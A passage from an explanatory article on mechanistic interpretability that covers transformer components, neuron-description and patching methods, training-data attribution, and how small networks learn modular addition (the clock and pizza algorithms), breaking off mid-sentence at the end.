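# Mechanistic interpretability of small neural networks, and why mapping their components becomes harder as models grow

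## The parts of a neural network and what it means to map them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by working out what its parts do. A neural network performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers choose the layout and the training data, and the training process then gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the procedure a language model uses to pick its next word, so researchers have to recover it from the trained weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

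A component is any building block of the network, down to a single neuron. Mapping a component means identifying which inputs activate it, how its activity affects the output, and which other components it connects to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing each part, and testing the description. According to the review, researchers have often skipped the testing and treated a plausible description as a finding.

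Mapping a network's components is a different aim from explaining a single prediction. Much of the earlier interpretability research asked why a model made one particular decision, and scored each word or pixel of the input by how much it had mattered. Such a score can show that the word "Mary" in a sentence influenced the answer "Mary", but not what happened in between or whether the same thing would happen with "Alice". A map of components should cover the whole class of cases, including sentences that nobody has tried yet. The term "mechanistic interpretability" is also used more broadly. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, apply it to any work that describes a model's internals, and note complaints that the field has reinvented older techniques under a new name.

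### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, and researchers have experimented on it for years. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary".

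The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), which retrained the GPT-2 architecture, reports a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a vector (a list of numbers) of length 768 for each token. The model looks up each token's vector and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

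These fourteen vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"). If $x$ is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + a + m$$

where $a$ is the sum of what the heads add and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. Nothing overwrites the stream. A later layer can cancel earlier information only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this to free up room.

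An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last position, the second "to", the head computes a query vector, and at every position up to that point it computes a key vector. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into shares that add up to one. It also computes a value vector at each position, mixes the values in proportion to those shares, and adds the result to the stream at the last position. A head that gives nearly all of its share to "Mary" therefore carries information about "Mary" to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one set of weights determines where a head copies from and another determines what it copies, so a researcher can study the two separately.

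Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer. A transformer with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". It would have to predict the next word in the sentence about the drink from the word "to" alone.

The MLP layer processes each position separately, and it contains the neurons, 3,072 of them in each layer of GPT-2 small. In the notation of *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), the layer computes

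$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

which is easier to follow for one neuron at a time. Each neuron has its own list of 768 input weights. It multiplies them with the 768 numbers in the stream, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through the function $\sigma$, which leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero. A total of 2 comes out as about 1.95, a total of −2 as about −0.05. That single number is the neuron's activation. The neuron also has 768 output weights, and it adds them to the stream, scaled by its activation. So the input weights determine what the neuron responds to, and the output weights determine what it does about it.

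After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit averaged 3.56 higher, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

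GPT-2 small's neurons all communicate through a stream with only 768 dimensions, one for every 48 neurons. A single dimension doesn't mean much on its own, because Elhage and colleagues showed that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons are better candidates for a map because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's total separately, so rotating them would change the model's behaviour.

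### Features, circuits and "Zoom In"

Much of the field's vocabulary and ambition comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They proposed studying neural networks as early biologists studied cells under the microscope, one small piece at a time. They put forward three claims: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks, which they called universality.

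A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The standard example is the curve detector, a neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1 that responds to curved edges with a particular orientation and a radius of around 60 pixels. Neighbouring neurons respond to the same curve at other angles, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues defined features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, though a single neuron was often enough to represent a feature.

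A neuron often has one readable meaning, but not always. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and researchers could find nothing that the three share. They called such a neuron polysemantic and attributed it to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Polysemantic neurons make connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons in a large model have one readable meaning.

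A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable task. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, a neuron that detects cars takes its input from window detectors and wheel detectors, and its weights favour windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. The wiring of the curve detectors is even plainer, and a reader can more or less see the algorithm in the weights. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer through a five-by-five grid of weights, with the positive weights lying along the shape of the curve. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights.

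"Zoom In" offers much less evidence for universality, its third claim. It reports finding curve detectors and a second kind of simple edge feature in four well-known vision networks, and calls this evidence anecdotal. It also calls all three of its claims speculative and compares them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. If circuits recur across models, work on a small network will help researchers understand a large one. Otherwise, they have to start again with every new model.

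The vocabulary changed slightly when researchers moved to language models. In "Zoom In" the nodes of a circuit are features, whereas Wang and colleagues, like most who work on transformers, build circuits out of whole components such as attention heads. This gives a coarser map, but the parts are easy to list. Elhage and colleagues worked on transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, partly because they had had much less success in understanding those layers.

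### Testing what a part does

Looking at what activates a component yields a correlation. To find out whether the component matters, researchers interfere with it while the model runs.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and seeing what changes. Removing an output by setting it to zero is arbitrary, because later components may depend on its usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. If a head passes on the name "Mary", later layers then still receive the signal that there is a name, but not which one. But an average can be a value the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre. The model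 may then perform worse for reasons unrelated to the component's job.

Activation patching tests whether a component causes a difference in output by replacing its activation with one from another run, which avoids made-up values. Rai and colleagues describe it with two prompts, "The capital city of France is" and the same phrase with Italy. A researcher runs the model on both and stores all the activations, then runs the France prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its stored Italy activation. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about the country. This tests whether the component is necessary for the answer. To test how far it is sufficient, the researcher copies its France activation into the Italy run and measures how much of "Paris" comes back.

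Patching detects only what differs between the prompts, so its results depend on which prompts the researcher chose to compare. Some components may encode that the answer should be a city, but patching them changes nothing because they do the same thing in both runs. Sharkey and colleagues make this point with the same pair of countries.

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by running it alone and measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. The gap between the two names' logits came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. However, they left every MLP layer in place, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first. High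 faithfulness also doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. If a model runs two copies of the same mechanism in parallel and either is enough, a circuit that includes only one will get a perfect score but omit the other.

### How small is small, and how large is large

The networks in this field differ in size by a factor of millions. The smallest one here is the one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which only adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's openly available 70-billion-parameter model, and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives those of a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The neuron counts below multiply the number of layers by the neurons in each, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language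 Models* (2026) does for six recent models. The one-layer transformer's parameter count is calculated from the dimensions of its matrices.

| Network | Parameters | Layers | Width of residual stream | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer toy | about 230,000 | 1 | 128 | 4 | 512 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 144 | 36,864 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | 5,120 | 2,293,760 |
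| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 3,904 | about 47 million |

Suppose a person spent one minute on each neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year. The toy network would take a long day and GPT-2 small about fifteen weeks. Llama 3 70B would take 19 years, and Kimi K2 nearly 400.

A model's parameter count is only a rough guide to its number of parts, though. Kimi K2 has fewer attention heads than Llama 3 70B because its designers wanted to reduce the computation needed for long inputs. It is also a mixture-of-experts model. In all but one of its layers, 384 small MLPs, called experts, replace the single large one, and the model selects eight of them for each token, plus one that is always on. Each token therefore passes through only about 1.1 million of the model's 47 million neurons, which is fewer than Llama 3 70B has. But the selection changes from token to token, so a complete map would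 have to cover all 47 million.

Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card lists 93 layers, and all but one have 896 experts of 3,072 neurons each, for a total of about 250 million neurons. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, each layer can select which earlier layers to draw on, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them all up equally. This matters for mapping because researchers trace information through GPT-2 small by treating the residual stream as a plain running sum, which is only an approximation in K3.

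## How a component is matched to patterns in the training data

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually start by running a large collection of text through the model and picking out the passages that activate the neuron most. They describe what those passages have in common, then test the description in two ways. They use it to predict the neuron's activation on new text, and they intervene on the neuron to check whether the model's output changes as the description implies. Finding and describing the passages is much easier than running these tests.

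### Collecting and describing

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) carried out these first two steps on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model has 65,536 MLP neurons, 4,096 in each layer, and they picked ten at random from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they computed the activation on every sentence in the training set, cut off after each word in turn. For example, "I love dogs" gives the fragments "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They gave the 25 fragments with the highest activations to graduate students in language processing, who noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. The students labelled a pattern shallow if it concerned wording, such as a shared last word, and semantic if it was a shared topic.

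The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted a pattern. One neuron in the first layer activated on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the sixth on military text ending in "base" or "bases". A neuron in layer 13 activated on text that broke off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in the last layer on text about television shows, whatever the final word was. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common from layer 10. As a check, Geva and colleagues deleted single words from the top fragments of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last word affected the activation more than deleting the first, but had less effect in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons depend less on exact wording.

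The paper's title comes from a comparison with a lookup table. A neuron's input weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text, and its output weights are the value, which should contain information about what comes next. To test whether the output weights contain this information, Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and compared the highest-scoring token with the one that followed the neuron's top fragment. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "each" above all other tokens, and "each" was the next word in 68% of its top 50 fragments, including "But when bees and wasps resemble".

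A few neurons in the upper layers work almost like entries in a lookup table, but in most neurons the link between key and value is much looser. A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer promotes most is not the top token of any individual neuron.

### Predicting and intervening

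In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) turned the last two steps into formal tests and applied them to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 300 neurons from the about 1,700 whose descriptions had scored best in an earlier automatic test.

Each description was treated as a set of words and phrases. If the description is right, the neuron activates on everything in the set and on nothing else. The neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description.

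The earlier test missed these errors because it used ordinary text. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "2000" and "2001". The description is wrong about one of the two numbers, but a few passages from a large collection will almost never include "2001". To find the error, a researcher has to write test cases based on the description.

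For the intervention, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on tasks the model could already do, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, patching in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They patched groups of neurons with similar descriptions, in tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, the neurons picked out by GPT-4's descriptions had no more effect than the same number of random neurons. Only those picked out by descriptions about numbers had more effect than random neurons. Neurons chosen by measuring how closely their activation followed the relevant words had much larger effects, but only when the researchers patched a large group. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

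A neuron's activation can closely follow a property of the text even if no later component uses that information. But if swapping in a different activation leaves the model's output unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the neuron is irrelevant, because many other neurons may carry the same information and outweigh the change.

Part of the problem is that the descriptions were based only on what activates a neuron, not on its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) added the tokens that a component promotes, computed much as Geva and colleagues had done. Descriptions that used these tokens better captured a component's effect on the output, and combining both kinds of information gave the best results overall.

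### What the top examples hide

The inputs that activate a neuron most are a tiny and unusual sample of its activity. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) tested neurons in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, by setting each one to zero and recording how much the network's performance changed on each of 50,000 images. The 15 images that activated a neuron most, which are the only ones that one popular description method uses, accounted for 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. Each mattered about nine times as much as a typical image, but there were too few of them to add up to much. Even the top 10% of images accounted for only 31%.

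A neuron's weak activations can represent different concepts from its strong ones. One neuron in the last part of ResNet-50 activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. Anyone who looked only at the images that activate it most would call it a snow neuron. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, which they fit to its whole range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports something similar in language models, where different topics tend to occupy different parts of a neuron's range.

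The choice of text can mislead too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied Google's language model BERT using sentences from four sources. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated "neuron 221" asked about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking a document or a walkie-talkie out of something. A researcher who saw only one of these sets would have had no reason to doubt the pattern in it. Across the four sources, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

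They also showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen them. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions, meaning arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of sentences picked at random.

They attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, with each source occupying its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other, and they resemble one another whether or not the direction means anything. Some meanings were consistent within a single source. In 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose within one source, but only 1.9% of pairs showed the same trend in all four.

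Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of BERT's final vector, which correspond to dimensions of the residual stream, not to neurons in an MLP layer. Researchers already had little reason to expect a single dimension of the stream to mean more than a random direction, so that half of the result doesn't carry over to MLP neurons, though the warning about relying on one source does. Geva and colleagues largely avoided this problem by searching the model's entire training set, which is impractical for a model trained on much of the web. But they didn't compare their results with random fragments, and only one student read each neuron's examples. Finding a pattern in three of 25 fragments is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although chance is unlikely to explain patterns that cover most of the fragments.

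### Reading the match from the weights

In the smallest transformers, researchers can skip the examples altogether and compute from the weights which patterns a component has learned. Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers. It consists only of the embedding matrix $W_E$, which contains the tokens' vectors, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

This product is a table with one entry for each pair of current and next tokens. Training pushes each entry towards a bigram statistic, the logarithm of the probability that the second token follows the first.

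Adding one layer of attention heads, with no MLP layer, adds one term for each head. If $d$ is the current token and $o$ a possible next token, and one leaves aside the effect of position, the logit of $o$ is

$$\text{logit}(o) = (W_U W_E)_{o,d} + \sum_h \sum_s A^h_{d,s}\,(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E)_{o,s}$$

Here $s$ runs over the tokens in the text so far, and $A^h_{d,s}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to $s$. The shares come from another table, $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, which contains a score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The matrix $W^h_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $W^h_{OV}$ combines the weights that determine what the head copies. Each head therefore links an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because other tokens can come between the first two.

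Their example is a head that has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head gives "keep" an attention share of 0.5 whenever the current token is "in" or "at", and that its copying table has a 4 for both "mind" and "bay" under "keep". After "keep it in", the head raises the logit of "mind" by 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is useful. But it also raises "bay" by 2, because the copying table depends only on the earlier token and the next one, not the current one. A head that promotes both correct phrases must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The bigram table can counteract this by lowering "bay" after "in", but it would do so even in sentences without "keep".

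Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. They also found that most heads in one-layer models mainly copy. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did so. Some of what the heads learn reflects how text splits into tokens. For example, "Ralph" is one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from an "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

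With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these tables has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, because they know how it works but nobody could keep all of it in mind. A list of skip-trigrams is also not quite equivalent to the model, because a head's attention shares must add up to one, so the share that "keep" receives depends on the other tokens in the sentence.

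The simple correspondence does not hold in full language models, where every layer adds to the stream between the embedding and the unembedding. *Bigram Subnetworks* searched such models for the smallest set of parameters that still predicts bigrams. That set contained less than 0.2% of the parameters, mostly in the first MLP layer, so the product $W_U W_E$ no longer contains the whole bigram table.

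### Tracing a component to the examples that formed it

The texts that activate a component in a finished model are not necessarily the ones that made it what it is. The most direct link between weights and training data comes from the arithmetic of training, which *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses to express a layer's weights in terms of its training examples. When gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a weight matrix, each example adds the product of an error signal $e_t$ and the input $x_t$ that the matrix received. The finished matrix $W$ is its starting value $W_0$ plus all of these additions, so its output on a new input $x$ is

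$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t^\top x)$$

Each training example contributes according to how similar its input was to the new one. But using this formula requires a record of every input and error signal from training. The formula also doesn't show what would have happened without a particular example, because removing it would have changed all later adjustments.

Influence functions address that second question. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this older statistical technique to neural networks. It estimates how some quantity $f$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

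$$\mathcal{I}(z, f) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

$L(z)$ is the model's error on the example, and the two gradients give the changes to the weights $\theta$ that would raise the error and $f$ fastest. $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total training error curves in each direction. The formula includes it because weights move less in directions where the error rises steeply. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. Even for a model with 14 million parameters, that is nearly 200 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did so for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

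Researchers disagree about whether the resulting scores are reliable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, incomplete training and the definition of influence itself, because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. The best check is to retrain the model without the examples that supposedly matter.

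Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for single attention heads. They restricted the formula to the weights of one head and chose an $f$ that measures how well the head performs its function. They studied induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text, in four models from the Pythia family of language models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. Pythia's training data is public, so outsiders can repeat the training in the original order. The highest-scoring examples were extremely repetitive. They included XML and LaTeX markup, database rows, and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg".

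Chen and colleagues then retrained the models through the period in which the heads form. Removing the top examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. Examples that scored highly for one induction head also affected the others, but had much less effect on other kinds of heads.

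Still, the heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the top examples were missing or repeated. They even kept developing when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the examples during part of training. Repetitive text seems to affect when an induction head forms more than whether it forms, so it would be wrong to say a particular XML file created the head. The formula also ignores indirect effects, such as when an example improves an earlier head that the induction head depends on.

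Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, linked attention heads to patterns in the training data without retraining the model, a two-layer, attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters. They made many small random changes to one head's weights and recorded how each change affected the model's overall error and its error on particular tokens. The head was probably helping to predict a token if the changes that made the model worse overall also made that token less likely in its context, and probably suppressing the token if they made it more likely.

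With 16 heads and many thousands of tokens, this gave a large table, which they broke down into its main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern related to where words begin and end, and all the heads shared it. The second separated the induction heads, and the earlier heads that feed them, from the rest. This separation appeared in each of four separately trained copies of the model, which is good evidence that the method picks up real structure. But the second pattern made up only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and it would have been harder to recognise without earlier work on the same model.

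Both approaches require much more computation in larger models. Baker and colleagues need a separate round of random changes for every component. Chen and colleagues computed influence scores for models with up to 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models to check the scores would have taken too much computation. According to *Traceprop* (2026), standard attribution methods need one or two extra passes over the whole training set, which often takes more computation than fine-tuning the model. Its alternative saves compressed gradients during training, so researchers must plan for it before training starts.

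## A small network understood in full: addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with a modulus of 113, then worked out from its weights how it gets the answer. Other researchers have since studied similar networks and revised the explanation several times.

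The network reads three tokens, $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and predicts the remainder at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the others stayed low, as expected if the network had memorised its examples. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training set, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This sudden late generalisation is called grokking.

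### How the network adds

The network places the numbers on a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. With $k=1$ the numbers go round the circle once, in order. With $k=2$ each step is twice as long, so they go round twice. The embedding matrix maps each number $a$ to the coordinates of its point, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, for a handful of frequencies $k$.

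Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. Write $A$ for the angle of $a$ and $B$ for the angle of $b$. The attention heads and the MLP layer add them with the identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\,\cos B + \cos A\,\sin B$$

The wrapping around comes for free, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The final weights compare the resulting angle with the angle $C$ of each candidate answer $c$, using one more identity:

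$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\,\cos C + \sin(A+B)\,\sin C$$

Since $A+B-C$ is the same as $w_k(a+b-c)$, this is largest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer. The network adds up the results over its frequencies, so apart from a weight for each frequency, the score of $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

When $p=7$, $a=5$ and $b=4$, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With $k=1$, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°, the angle of the number 2. The candidates then score as follows.

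| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but neighbouring answers score close to it. Adding the second frequency widens the gap from 0.38 to 1.60, because both waves are high only at the right answer. Additional frequencies matter much more with a modulus of 113, where any single frequency would give some wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer.

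### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding matrix, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention shares and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as $a$ and $b$ changed. Two of the four heads roughly computed products of sines and cosines at one frequency, and the other two mostly made the embeddings larger. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation.

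The outputs also fit the algorithm. The network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in all. The sum of cosines above, with one fitted weight for each of the five frequencies, accounts for 95% of the logits' variance.

The periodic weights could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies from the logits one at a time. Removing any of the five greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

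### What changes before test accuracy does

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much each saved copy of the network relied on them. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. A network that has only memorised its examples should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss.

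The network memorised the training set until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through that set). From then until epoch 9,400, training and test accuracy hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall because the network was already shifting to the trigonometric algorithm. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, because the general algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks did not grok.

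So the jump in accuracy came at the end of a gradual change. But both measures use the finished network's frequencies and don't predict when the jump will come.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced why each neuron ends up with one frequency. They used a simpler network without attention, mostly with a modulus of 23. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency has a phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts, in both the neuron's input weights and its output weights. A frequency grows fastest if it starts out large and its output phase is already close to double its input phase. Growth accelerates, so a small initial advantage is enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron.

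A single neuron still gives a poor answer, because its output contains unwanted terms that depend on its phase. A proof by He and colleagues shows that these terms largely cancel when many neurons with evenly spread phases share a frequency. Their idealised network then has a peak at the right answer and peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, these smaller peaks would fall on 3 and 1.

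Their account of grokking also has three stages, but the timing differs. In their network the weights were still growing when test loss began its sharp fall, whereas in the network of Nanda and colleagues the weights had been shrinking for thousands of epochs. The two experiments used different moduli, amounts of data and strengths of weight decay, any of which could explain the difference in timing. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out a more basic gap in analyses that begin by writing the weights as waves, which is that they assume waves are the right description. It sets out to derive the waves from statistics of the training data instead.

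### The clock and the pizza

The trigonometric algorithm is now called the clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the network could lead it to learn a different algorithm. They used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to weight $a$ and $b$ equally.

The network with fixed attention also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, 3 and 5 add up to 8, and so do 2 and 6. Both midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 4, at different distances. The midpoint of 12 and 8, which also add up to 8 on a clock, lies on the same line on the far side of the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the region closest to that line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. The network only has to find which pair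 of slices contains the midpoint.

The weakness of this method is pairs on opposite sides of the clock. 1 and 7 should give 8, and 2 and 8 should give 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. The formula for the score contains this weakness as an extra factor:

$$\text{score}_{\text{pizza}}(c) = \sum_k \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

With a modulus of 7, the numbers 5 and 1 are nearly opposite on the circle for $k=1$, so the factor is only 0.22. The right answer, 6, then scores 0.22, and its neighbours score 0.14. For $k=2$ the factor is 0.90, so adding this second frequency compensates for the weak first one.

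Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle of the embedding at a time. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, and the clock formula for 75%. The network with fixed attention answered 33% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91% with three. The standard transformer reached 100% with only three circles.

According to Zhong and colleagues, the difference arises because the clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values. ReLU, the function these networks use for $\sigma$, keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, so a network can easily get an absolute value by adding the outputs of two neurons with opposite weights. As they varied the network's width and the strength of attention, the network switched abruptly between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect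 pizzas in parallel, and others used no circle at all.

Neither account explained how the neurons do their part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that earlier work had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not the steps in between. They found that in pizza networks the neurons of one frequency approximate an integral:

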